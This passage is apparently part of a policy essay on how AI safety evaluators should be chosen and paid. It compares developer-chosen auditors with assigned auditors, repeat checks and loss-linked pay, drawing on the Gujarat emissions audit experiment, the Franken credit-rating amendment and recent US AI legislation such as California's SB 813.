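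The parts of the package probably depend on each other. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. Repeat checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and neither assignment nor checks would help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The experiment is strong evidence that the package worked in one industry over two years, but it doesn't show that assignment would work alone.

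### Checking an AI evaluator's work

Repeat checks would be harder to interpret in AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings, but a second red team may break a system only because it tried something new. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the first team did poor work, though repeated disagreements could be informative.

Suppose a second team rechecks ten of an evaluator's passes each year. Assume, using invented rates, that it finds a serious missed flaw in 10% of cases if the evaluator is careful and 40% if the evaluator is lenient. A careful evaluator would then have four or more misses in only about one year out of 80, while a lenient one would have that many in roughly five years out of eight. In the earlier example of an insurer with 100 policies, a careful evaluator had as many claims as a typical lenient one in about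 one year out of seven. Ten rechecks can therefore be better than claims on 100 policies at distinguishing careful evaluators from lenient ones, and they don't require waiting for losses to occur.

The second team would have to test the same version of the system soon after the first team, and have no reason to protect that team. The colleges in Gujarat never audited these plants themselves, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. AI evaluators who recheck each other's work would face that temptation from the start.

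### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, the US Senate tried to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured securities such as CDOs by passing Senator Al Franken's amendment to the financial reform bill. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) includes the amendment's full text.

Under the amendment, an issuer seeking a first rating would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of asking an agency directly. The board would pick the agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, and could not consider the issuer's preference. Investor representatives would hold most of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. The issuer would still pay the agency a "reasonable fee".

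The board would also review each agency at least once a year, checking how the securities it rated had performed and how accurate its ratings were compared with other agencies'. It could then give more work to the agencies that did better. An agency whose AAA-rated securities performed badly wouldn't owe investors anything, but it could lose future assignments, which would weakly tie its revenue to investors' losses.

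Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from agencies they chose, as long as they said which rating came from the agency the board assigned. This would have allowed some rating shopping, but investors could have compared these additional ratings with the assigned agency's.

Congress weakened the plan in the final Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939F required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC was supposed to use the Senate's version unless it found a better alternative, but the wording gave it a lot of discretion.

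The SEC raised several difficulties in its request for comments. Agencies that were sure of getting work might charge too much, but if the board set fees too low, agencies might do less analysis or refuse to take part. Political pressure might influence ratings. Investors might also think the government stood behind an assigned rating, although the amendment required a disclaimer to the contrary. Because the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding structured ratings, a lottery weighted by capacity would have sent most deals back to them, while an equal lottery would have sent many to agencies with little experience of such work.

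The staff reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. Their report came out in December 2012, about five months late. The law firm Orrick summarised its three options as assigning agencies, changing the existing programme for unsolicited ratings, or paying agencies in some other way. The staff recommended a roundtable instead of choosing one, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that they wanted more research before any decision. The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013, according to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, but no assignment system followed. The instruction to create one is still in the copy of the US Code published by PolicyRisk.

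The amendment seems to have failed because Congress let the SEC decide whether to act, and the SEC kept studying the question. Nobody tried assignment, so the failure is weak evidence about whether assigned agencies would have rated more accurately.

### Who chooses under the new AI laws

The new American AI laws mostly regulate who may evaluate and let the developer choose the evaluator. California's SB 813 is the clearest example. A version without the liability shield became law on 9 September 2026, although Weil had reported in July that the bill had failed. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

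The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how evaluators can qualify as IVOs. Developers don't have to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out the old practice in CDO ratings of paying the full fee only if the bank accepted the grade. An IVO could still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract.

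The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, covering problems such as conflicts of interest and failure to follow appropriate standards. It doesn't have to consider how often the systems an IVO approved later caused harm. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

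The ban on result-based payment could be a problem for a company with AIUC's business model. If a developer can buy the insurance only after passing, the evaluator earns a commission only on passes. California might accept this because the commission comes from an insurance sale, but the rule doesn't clearly allow revenue tied to insured losses.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other American laws and bills. In Connecticut's pilot, the Department of Consumer Protection approves the IVOs, and companies decide whether to use them. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name a body to license them.

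The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the US Department of Commerce. It grew out of a June 2026 draft that would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which is almost the opposite of making evaluators liable for their mistakes. In December 2026, the publication Transformer reported that a revised version of the bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the original version, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO.

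The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer also described, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers could not choose their evaluators, but the government would have to recruit and keep the experts that IVOs are meant to supply.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something closer to the Franken amendment. Developers would pay mandatory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the IVO. A developer could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but could not ask for a different one just because it expected a better result. IVOs would compete by submitting test plans, and price would count only among plans that were technically good enough.

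| Law or proposal | Who licenses | Who chooses | Who pays | What happens to a lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the developer | The agency can suspend or remove it |
| Connecticut's pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | The developer | It could presumably lose its approval |
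| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | The developer | The developer | It could presumably lose its licence |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | A designation and oversight body | The fund's administrator | Developers, through mandatory fees | It redoes poor work at its own expense, and may get less work or lose its licence |

The pooled fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The oversight body would review some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. This is close to the Gujarat package, except that evaluators would earn fees for completing agreed stages of work, not for accuracy.

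Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. They work for organisations in or close to the evaluation business, which would probably gain from a mandatory fund. Meanwhile, developers still choose their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, and Anthropic then made an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture.

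### Can the assigning body be trusted?

Weil's doubt that governments have the expertise to spot lenient IVOs also applies to assigning evaluators to developers. Choosing an evaluator by lottery takes no expertise, but someone has to decide which evaluators may enter, how much each evaluation should cost and whose work has been good.

Repeat checks make the last of these easier. Gujarat's regulator didn't need to know a plant's true emissions to see that an auditor's readings were always lower than a college's. An AI fund could likewise compare two teams' results without deciding whether a model was safe. It would still have to choose the second team and judge which missed flaws were serious.

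Setting the fee may be harder. The Gujarat researchers could base their fee on the regulator's standard charges for taking samples. But red teaming has no natural end, so a fixed fee encourages the evaluator to stop early, and an hourly rate encourages it to continue too long. Asking IVOs to bid with detailed test plans would help if the administrator knew enough to recognise a weak plan.

Capture could do more damage when an administrator assigns evaluators, because a captured administrator could send every developer to a lenient evaluator, while a single lenient evaluator affects only its own clients. Kalkar and colleagues would keep developers and IVOs out of the fund's governance. But the fund's experts would probably come from the same small group as qualified evaluators, many of whom share professional networks and opinions with people at the companies they test. Giving the seats to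 users wouldn't necessarily solve this. Investors such as insurers would have helped run Franken's board, and insurers kept more risky securities when their capital rules became more lenient.

Evaluators that are sure of getting work also have less reason to do it well. The SEC worried about this, and the Franken amendment was meant to address it by giving more work to agencies with better records. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate, and that difference seems to have mattered. Evaluators paid by developers do compete harder, but partly over who will be easiest to pass.

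Paying evaluators when they agree with a second team could discourage unusual attacks. An evaluator would do well by running the attacks it expected the other team to run, and an unusual attack that found something new might look like an error. A fund could avoid this by letting the evaluator demonstrate its finding before anyone scored the disagreement. The pooled fund would also pay separately for new testing methods.

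Assigning a new evaluator every year would waste what the last one learned about a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know the client is expensive, as in financial auditing. That seems right for frontier developers too, although a team that stays for several years has more time to become friendly with the developer's staff.

Assignment also leaves the developer in control of its models and records. It could give an unwelcome evaluator slow or limited access and hope for a lenient report. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes over access and let the IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding records would no longer help a developer pass.

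### Adding a loss link

Assignment and loss links could support each other, because assignment reduces what an evaluator gains by being lenient, while a loss link makes it bear part of the resulting harm. In the first worked example, an evaluator that bore 5% of the expected harm, and would lose a $100,000 customer by being strict, gained by passing any system with less than $2 million of expected harm. An assigned evaluator on a flat fee wouldn't lose future business by being strict, so it would gain only what it saved by testing less, perhaps $20,000. The same 5% stake would then deter it from passing any system with more than $400,000 of expected harm.

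Repeat checks could deter evaluators from skipping tests without any insurance. If a second team rechecks 20% of passes and detects half of the skipped tests, an evaluator that skips a test has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty then has to exceed $200,000 to outweigh the $20,000 saved. That is more than the fee for one evaluation, so the evaluator would need to lose future assignments as well.

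However, assigning evaluators while also tying their revenue to insured losses could make them too strict, because an assigned evaluator doesn't lose a client when it fails a good system. The second team should therefore recheck some failures as well as passes, and the fund should penalise both kinds of mistake.

AIUC's commission would be a poor way to tie evaluators' pay to losses, because AIUC earns it by selling policies to developers that pass. The fund could instead hold back part of each evaluator's fee for two or three years and pay out less of it if claims on the approved systems were unexpectedly high. Insurers would carry the losses and report the claims to the fund. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, insurers would already receive the findings relevant to the systems they cover.

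The table shows how far each arrangement would meet the four conditions. The first and third conditions here also cover penalties other than insured losses.

| Condition | Assignment with repeat checks | Loss link alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency costs the evaluator more than it earns | Yes, if poor work costs it future assignments | Only with a large stake | Yes, with a smaller stake |
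| Insured losses track harm to end users | Not by itself, but checks can cover uninsured harms | No | Same as with assignment |
| Penalties arrive soon enough and are foreseeable | Yes, for flaws a second team can find | Mostly for small, frequent losses | Yes, for both |
| Developers can't go elsewhere | Only if assignment is compulsory | No | Only if assignment is compulsory |

Repeat checks matter most for the second condition. A fund could order new tests of whether a model gives discriminatory answers or helps with biological weapons, even if no insurer would ever pay for those harms. But a second team that shares the first team's blind spots will miss the same catastrophic flaw, and also tying the evaluator's revenue to losses wouldn't help much if the loss was far larger than the evaluator could pay.

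Only the law can fully meet the fourth condition, and no American law now in force requires a developer to accept an evaluator chosen by someone else. AIUC could partly meet it on its own. It already accredits the auditors that developers choose from, so it could assign them at random, pay them from pooled fees and have a second firm recheck a fifth of their work. Auditors could then no longer win clients within AIUC-1 by being lenient, though developers could still leave for another standard and AIUC would still profit from the policies it sold.
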